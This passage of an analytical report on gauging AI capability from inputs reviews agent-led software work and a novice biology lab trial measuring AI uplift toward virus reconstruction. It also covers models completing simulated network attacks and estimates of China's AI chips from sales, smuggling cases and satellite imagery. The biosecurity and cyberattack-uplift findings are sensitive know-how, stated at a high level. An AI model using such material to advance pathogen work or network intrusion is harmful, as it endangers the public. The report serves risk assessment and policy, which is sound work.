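Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways, so the weakness was not limited to one company's model. Stronger models have come out since.

A firm with 10,000 chips and no experts could apparently rely on agents like these to install software, fix faults and run experiments. But nobody at the firm would know when an agent had given up on a good idea too soon. This matters less if the firm only wants to catch up, because it can copy a published design and measure its progress against a known score. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases of agents beating human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of small models. They don't know how much of the work at leading developers is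 open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on an existing measure. If it is mostly steady improvement, their experiment understates how useful agents are to a chip buyer.

### The eleven-day rewriting of Bun

Agents did much better on a job with a clear definition of success. Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another programming language. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

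He has a conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Others can at least check that the new version is in use. Willison (2026) found traces of it in the files of Anthropic's programming tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

Sumner had a set of tests and experience that a buyer without experts would have lacked. The tests contained over a million separate checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in, so agents could find most of their own mistakes. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, which included porting a similar tool by hand. Before the agents began, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and he tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. When the agents began undoing one another's work, he changed their instructions. He spent most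 of the 11 days watching for such problems. Nineteen known faults still got past the tests, and his team has since fixed them.

The tests mattered so much because errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time. Without any checks, it completes the whole job correctly about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try at each step, its success rate rises to 99.75% per step and about 95% for the whole job. No such test exists for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

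The Bun case gives officials reason to worry about a buyer who wants to reproduce existing software that has good tests, as much AI software does. It gives them less reason to worry about a buyer who has nobody like Sumner to supervise the agents, because unsupervised agents might have spent the same $165,000 overwriting one another's files.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

People who want to use a finished model to cause harm need help with the harmful task, not with AI. For biology, the best evidence of how much help they get is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were recruited around Boston and were mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading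 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

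The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three of the tasks. The table compares the result with two sets of predictions.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

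The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance. But so few people finished that the trial could also easily have missed an effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore hinder novices slightly or help them quite a lot, although the model gives an 86% probability that it helps at least a little. The clearest sign of help was in keeping cells alive, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

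Tests on a computer had suggested a much larger benefit. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, one trial author recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of answering correctly. An official who had seen only results like these would have greatly overestimated what a novice with AI could do in a laboratory.

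The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and its five tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified. Someone who passed all five could not necessarily have run a whole project. However, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users might have got more help.

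There are still few results from later models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Those using Reflection's model scored lower than those using Kimi K3, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models were still at an early stage. Until trials like these finish, officials have to estimate how much of the 2025 result still holds.

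### The dispute over de-skilling

The estimate depends on why so few novices succeeded. Better models may not help much if the novices lacked hands-on practice, but if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result is already out of date.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that practice will remain the main obstacle. She regards AI advice as only more written instruction, which does not pass on tacit knowledge. A novice also can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment, materials and water. Her example is a Soviet anthrax plant that had full protocols and samples but took five years to produce the weapon, partly because it needed visits from the designers. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, similarly discusses the muscle memory and trained senses that laboratory workers acquire from mentors.

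Others argue that technology is removing these obstacles. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* quotes three researchers, two of them at RAND, who accept that some groups lack access to the right laboratories but say such barriers "are falling apart". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work claiming that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from DNA bought from a supplier.

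An analysis of the trial's records supports part of this view. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use, and that 2026 models gave better advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

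The results across tasks also suggest that novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. The researchers had expected novices to find it hard to keep cells alive, because this depends on careful handling and on recognising healthy cells by eye. But more than half succeeded even without AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video can evidently teach some of what people used to learn from a mentor. The models did worst at choosing and assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysing sequences. People can write down how to do that analysis, and developers can make models better at it.

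A novice with better advice would still have to make decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. This resembles the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI research. The benchmark may be too strict, because it scores agents against the laboratory's actual decision, and another choice might have been as good.

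Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for a whole weapons programme. She points out that most assessments look only at the first stage, designing or making the agent, while a weapon also requires production at scale, stabilisation, testing and a means of dispersal. Each stage needs different skills. The reanalysis provides no evidence about those later stages. For single laboratory tasks, though, novices' inexperience probably offers less protection now than it did in 2025.

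Forecasters seem to agree that laboratory work is only part of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents considered the possibility that, in a future repeat of the trial, AI would make novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

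Most of this research concerns novices, but an experienced biologist can recognise bad advice and already has laboratory skills. AI may help an experienced biologist less than a beginner in relative terms and still bring the biologist closer to a weapon. The 5.2% figure should therefore give little reassurance to an official who learns that a group has both a good model and a trained biologist.

### Attacks that happen entirely on computers

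A cyberattack requires no manual skill, because a model can run the commands itself. It can also read the response within seconds and try something else, whereas a laboratory worker may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. In AISI's simulated company network, described earlier, operators supplied access and a goal, and the two best closed models completed the whole attack without further help in six and seven of ten attempts.

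Those results are not directly comparable with the 5.2% in the laboratory, because they measure a model working alone, while the laboratory test measures a person advised by a model. That difference is important for officials because a group with no hackers can direct a model to attack a network, but a group with no biologists has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

An attacker still needs some skill of their own. On a real network, someone has to choose a worthwhile target, find a way in, avoid getting caught, and turn access into money or damage. Models can help with these tasks too, but the simulation, which had no defenders, provides much less evidence of how well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026, so a simulation is no longer the only evidence that a model can carry out most of an attack.

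### A rule for estimating how much skill an actor needs

The cases suggest that an actor needs less skill of its own when software can do the work and when someone can check quickly and cheaply whether each step succeeded.

| Task | Can software carry it out? | Is there a quick check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Bun | Yes | Yes, over a million tests | Finished in 11 days under an expert |
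| Attacking the simulated network | Yes | Usually, since access either works or fails | Best models finished 6 or 7 times in 10 |
| Answering a new research question | Yes | No | Original authors rejected both papers |
| Laboratory tasks for novices | No | Often slow | About 6% finished the core sequence |

Training a large model falls between Bun and the research question. Software can do nearly all of the work, and small experiments give fairly quick results, but the final run is too expensive to repeat many times. By this rule, a buyer with chips and agents but no experts could probably train a decent small model, while training a frontier model would be much riskier.

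A laboratory run by robots is a harder case because the work is physical but software can order it. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. The model designed mixtures for making a harmless fluorescent protein, the robots prepared them, and the results went back to the model. After more than 36,000 experiments in six months, the cost of making the protein had fallen to $422 a gram, compared with the previous best of $698.

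This result is evidence for the rule about execution and checking, which predicts success here because robots could carry out the model's designs and measurements came back after every round. A rule based only on whether work is digital or physical would have predicted failure. The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests, though. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the people at Ginkgo improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the experiments at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

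People also chose the problem, set the limits and built the laboratory. The laboratory's customers need fewer skilled workers only because Ginkgo employs them. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists in general use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, where few have anything like Ginkgo's robots. An account with an automated laboratory is therefore an acquisition worth an official's attention, much like a large account with a company that rents out chips. The laboratory can check its customers and refuse suspicious work.

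If agents do replace scarce engineers, a purchase of chips becomes better evidence of capability. In the original example, 100 of 1,000 organisations bought a large cluster, and only 10 of them could build a dangerous system. Suppose the other 90 lacked only skill, and agents now supply enough of it for half of them. Then 55 of the 100 buyers are capable, and the chance that a buyer is capable rises from 10% to 55%. The likelihood ratio for owning a cluster also rises, from 11 to 21, because fewer buyers are held back by a lack of skill. Cheaper training has the opposite effect, since it lets organisations without clusters build the system too. Officials who learned in 2024 that a stock of chips meant little without good engineers will need to check every year or so whether that is still true.

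## How acquisitions are counted and turned into estimates

Officials can seldom count a firm's chips in person, and nobody keeps a full register of AI chips, let alone of who rents them. Analysts therefore estimate the totals from company accounts, customs entries, court papers and satellite photographs. They usually give totals in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

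The likely error depends on how the chips reached their user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's AI compute by route:

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
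| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

For legal purchases, the top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom. For smuggled chips, it is about seven times the bottom.

### Sales and customs records

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report, divides it among their products, and divides each product's share by an estimated average price. The companies seldom disclose exact sales, so an error in the estimated price also makes the count wrong. For example, if a company earned $10 billion from a chip that cost between $25,000 and $35,000, it sold between 286,000 and 400,000 of them.

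Sales figures show who owns chips, but Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Analysts can also miss products they don't class as AI chips. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that publishes on AI risk, reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI in 2026 because these cards fall just under the export limits.

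Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can also mislead. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly. But they have fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

Customs records show the declared type, value, origin and destination of goods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

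Differences between two countries' records of the same trade can be a sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, since an importing country may record where goods were made and an exporting country where they were first sent. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips. The drop makes smuggling a more likely explanation, although the new paperwork would also have slowed legal trade.

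### Smuggling cases

In October 2025, the Houston company Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Cipher Brief reports that they used false shipping records and exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 6,400 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China. An official who assumed that all $160 million of chips had arrived would overestimate the number in China by a factor of more than three.

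Most of the other cases are unproven. Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but they identify only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the remaining 50,000 may have gone to China.

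Epoch AI then has to allow for smuggling that nobody caught:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect 25% of smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. If 130,000 of the chips in known cases actually arrived, the total number smuggled would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

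As a check, Epoch AI estimates the trade by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers, but a dealer's yearly sales might be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This method gives a central estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into one of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

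### Satellite images and power use

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a shipment of chips. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that works out how much power the computers use. Then it converts power to chips:

number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including servers and network

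xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has capacity for about 200,000 chips and an expected supply of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kW per chip. At the same ratio, the firm with 10,000 chips would need 15 MW.

Epoch AI believes that its estimates of computing power supply fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its cooling model was more accurate than this in tests, but Epoch AI had adjusted it using some of the test data, so it may be less accurate on a new site. The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's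 site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Satellites cannot photograph the chips, so analysts infer the type from what the owner is known to have bought and when. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts also judged that one building at the site in Inner Mongolia was running in May 2026, because cars were parked outside and coloured streaks in the image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. By August, they estimated that the site had 170 MW of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. If Huawei's chips performed as rated, that would be enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The images do not show whether Huawei uses the chips for one training run or for thousands of customers.

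Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%). The database can easily miss sites below 100 MW, so it would probably miss the firm with 10,000 chips. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Coverage of China is especially poor, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

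Images are most useful for checking what companies claim about construction. In April 2025, the builders of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that they had not finished the foundations. Once a building is complete, its outside changes little, so later images reveal much less about what happens inside.

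### Rented compute

According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the finished model. An inspector who counted every chip in China would have missed those servers. Some deals are much larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a $1.2 billion agreement with a Japanese provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

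A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the most training compute it could have supplied to that customer. An official with these records would no longer have to guess the length of a run, but would still need to know what the customer was using the chips for and whether it also rented from other providers.

Officials mostly do not have these records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would give a figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents from press reports, company statements and earnings calls. Its upper bound, all the chips sold since 2022 minus those not available to rent, was about 9 million, or 13 times as high. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower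 bound. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making providers verify their customers' identities, and ChinaTalk wants the government to put such a rule into effect. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres will be hard to enforce unless providers know who their customers are.

### Knowing the buyer

A provider may know exactly how much it sold and still be wrong about who bought it. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council says all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to China's military, but the export rules for AI did not cover their subsidiaries. The sales were apparently lawful, and the customers did not have to hide anything.

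Developers also differ in which customers they allow. Google lets customers in Singapore and Hong Kong use its services if they do not use them for distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, but restricts access in China and Hong Kong. An official who asked both companies how many Chinese customers they had might therefore get answers based on different definitions.

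Suppose one parent controls five companies in three countries, each of which rents 2,000 chips. Each customer looks unremarkable, but the parent has the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples. However, adding a subsidiary's chips to the parent's total would exaggerate what the parent can do if the subsidiary uses them to run an ordinary local business.

The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, where vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to get round export controls. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners, and that officials track key people as well as company names, because founders and staff often reappear in new firms. With these checks, officials would know whose capability to reassess, but not what a buyer can build.

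### Staff and publications

Analysts can also find evidence of skill by using the names and employers listed on scientific papers to track where experienced researchers work and when they move. TIME reports that a Stanford analysis of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough found that more than half had never left China to study or work. An official who looked only for staff returning from American companies would have missed most of them.

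Counting patents or citations gives a much cruder estimate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Chinese entities filed 69.7% of the world's AI patents and that Chinese researchers received 20.6% of citations, compared with 12.6% for the United States. But American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, while China produced 30. Ranking the two countries by patents would therefore put them in the wrong order, and nobody has measured how large the error would be for a single firm.

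Secrecy makes the problem worse, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. A company that stops publishing may have abandoned its research or found something valuable. Hiring records are a little more informative because even a secretive company needs staff, but job titles rarely show whether a team works well together.

### Testing released models

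Once outsiders can use a model, they can give it tasks and record how often it succeeds. They no longer have to guess how well its developer used the chips, though they still have to infer what the model could do for a skilled user on a real target. The measured success rate may be far off when it comes from only a few attempts, such as Kimi K3's ten on the simulated company network.

Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to test or that only better software would bring out, and they overstate the abilities of a model whose developer tuned it to do well on them. Outside testers can usually examine a model only around the time of its release, when it is too late to stop the purchases that made it possible.

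### How far ahead is the United States?

China is a good case for comparing these methods because analysts have estimated both its compute and the quality of its models. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, but that Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of the mismatch between the compute gap and the model gap to distillation.

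The ratio of 16 is within the range of other estimates, which run from 5 to more than 20. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, a ratio of 5. Epoch AI's customs estimate gives a ratio of about 7. ChinaTalk compares its total of 2.8 million for China with about 20 million worldwide, so the ratio would be about 6 if the United States had all the rest. But King estimates that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States, a ratio of more than 20.

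These estimates measure different things. King counts what Chinese companies own, ChinaTalk adds what they rent, and the supercomputer figures count machines by location, regardless of who uses them. The gap may also have widened since 2025.

The figure of six and a half months is easier to confirm. Measurements of leading open models, many of them Chinese, gave lags of about three to eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that part of the variation comes from uneven release dates. If a Chinese model scores between two American models released in January and April, an analyst could measure the lag from either date, and the results would differ by three months.

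Gaps in test scores are no substitute. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, but a 6% gap might represent a month of progress on one test and a year on another.

### What the shortfall predicts

To turn a shortage of compute into a lag, an analyst needs to know how fast effective compute grows. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Then:

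lag in months = 12 × log(shortfall) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 16-fold shortfall corresponds to a lag of 12 × log(16) / log(15), or about 12 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and the predicted lag is about 10 months. 80,000 Hours cites a prediction of 13 months based on compute alone, which would correspond to 13-fold growth a year.

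| Estimate of the shortfall | Ratio | Lag with 15-fold growth | Lag with 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 | 7 months | 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | 6 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, customs | 7 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | 16 | 12 months | 10 months |
| King | over 20 | over 13 months | over 10 months |

With a ratio of 5 to 7, the predicted lag is six to nine months, which overlaps with the lag measured in tests. Much of the mismatch between predictions and tests therefore depends on which chip count the analyst chose.

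The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The ratio between the two countries' largest training runs is the same as the ratio between their total stocks.
- Developers in both countries have equally efficient methods at any given date.
- Compute grows at the same rate in both countries, so the ratio stays constant.
- Effective compute alone determines how good a model is.
- The tests measure the same ability in both countries' models.

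The growth rates are also uncertain. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, and if efficiency also triples each year, a 16-fold shortfall would mean a lag of more than 14 months.

Faster gains in efficiency would shorten the lag, but estimates of those gains depend on what they measure. A commenter on the MIRI analysis argued that its high rate came largely from models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute inefficiently, so later developers could match them with less compute without improving on the best methods. A follower that only wants to match an older American model may still catch up at this faster rate.

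### Why the observed lag is shorter

The first assumption is probably wrong, but correcting it does not necessarily shorten the predicted lag. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. If China concentrated its chips on a few training runs, its best developers could be much less than 16-fold behind. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Each of those two companies may have been more than 16-fold behind, which makes Zhipu's strong GLM models harder to explain.

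Counting rented compute could shorten the predicted lag from 12 months to about 10, assuming 15-fold growth, because renting raises China's total in ChinaTalk's count from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This correction is valid only if the original ratio left out rented chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because communication with distant data centres is slow. This delay seems unlikely to matter much, since the heavy communication during training happens inside the data centre. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

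Published methods cannot by themselves explain a lag below 12 months, because the calculation already assumes that Chinese developers know everything American ones do. They could help indirectly, by saving a follower the compute that the leader used on failed experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods. However, Gan fitted the model to an assumed lag and catch-up time, so the 81% is an illustration, not a measurement of China.

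80,000 Hours favours distillation as the explanation. It cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and is worth as much as a fourfold increase in chips. Such an increase would reduce the shortfall from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4 and the lag to about six months, almost exactly what 80,000 Hours reports. This match is not independent support for the estimate, because attributing the whole unexplained difference to distillation would give nearly the same number. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that copied answers give a model a useful start in reasoning but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, credits Chinese talent and loopholes in the export controls as well as distillation.

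Finally, the tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are, so the true lag could be eight months or more. Comparing only released models also makes the lag look smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that when Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

If the real shortfall is sixfold and the real lag is eight months, nothing remains for distillation to explain. With a 16-fold shortfall and a six-month lag, six months remain. The present evidence does not rule out either case, so an official should not treat the difference between predicted and observed lags as a measurement of copying. Better evidence would separate the explanations:

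| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| China concentrates its chips on a few runs | Training records for the best Chinese models |
| Rented compute | Cloud providers' records of customers and chip-hours |
| Published methods | Retraining Chinese designs with known compute and no copied answers |
| Distillation | Whether the lag is shortest in the skills developers copied, and grows there after access ends |
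| Flattering tests | New private tests given to both countries' models |

### Combining indicators

Before combining two estimates, an official should trace both back to what somebody observed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was an early attempt to estimate how many chips smugglers took to China. ChinaTalk built its smuggling estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. The three totals are fairly close, but because the later two draw on the first, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations.

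A range can also be too narrow when the estimates behind it share evidence. Epoch AI averaged its two smuggling estimates, which raised the bottom of the range from about 200,000 to 290,000. Averaging narrows a range because independent errors partly cancel. But Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, and both rely partly on the same journalists, so their errors may not be independent.

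ChinaTalk did the opposite with its national total, roughly adding up the four low figures for the bottom of its range and the four high figures for the top, as if every error would go in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2.2–4.0 million. The right range is probably in between, because a mistake about smuggling need not affect the count of Huawei's chips. A second ChinaTalk estimate, made without knowledge of the first result and based on how much compute China's models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. Its author warned that both might be wrong in ways that happened to match.

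An official should then give a range and a probability, and avoid the word "could", which made the estimates of Libya's weapons programme hard to use. Suppose he is 90% sure that a firm has 10,000 chips. If it has them, he thinks there is a 30% chance that it will use them for one large training run next year, and a 50% chance that such a run would succeed. The probability that the firm successfully trains a large model next year is then about 14%. If he also reports that the run would probably use between 5 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a minister can compare the risk with other risks.

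The result of testing the model itself should usually override an estimate based on inputs. Suppose two officials use a firm's purchases to estimate the chance that its model can carry out a certain attack. One says 10% and the other says 30%. A capable model would pass a particular test 80% of the time, and an incapable one 2%. If the model passes, the officials' estimates rise to 82% and 94%. If it fails, they fall to about 2% and 8%. Either way, the officials now largely agree.

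A good test of a model is much weaker evidence about the developer's next model, or about how many copies of the current one the developer can run, so the official still needs to count chips to answer those questions. He should also give less weight to a model's failure on a test if the testers had little time or poor software, because a more determined user might get it to succeed.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

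Inputs matter most when a developer keeps its model secret, because there are no scores to rely on instead. Gan's analysis shows why such secrecy would be a serious problem for an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work can progress faster than it could have at the start. In his example, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six after two years. The figures are illustrative, but inspectors would need to count new chips and audit how their owners use them.

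A national total would not help find a secret project. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for China differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would be too small to detect in the total. Yet at 40% utilisation, that cluster could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, several times California's threshold.

Satellite images would give analysts a better chance of finding a large cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW if it used as much power per chip as Colossus, and a site of that size usually has visible cooling equipment and a substation. Chips spread over many small buildings would be harder to detect, but it would also be harder to train one model on all of them. If analysts find a large site, they can estimate the largest model its owner could train there. They would need access to the site, its records or its staff to learn whether the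 owner has trained a model that large.
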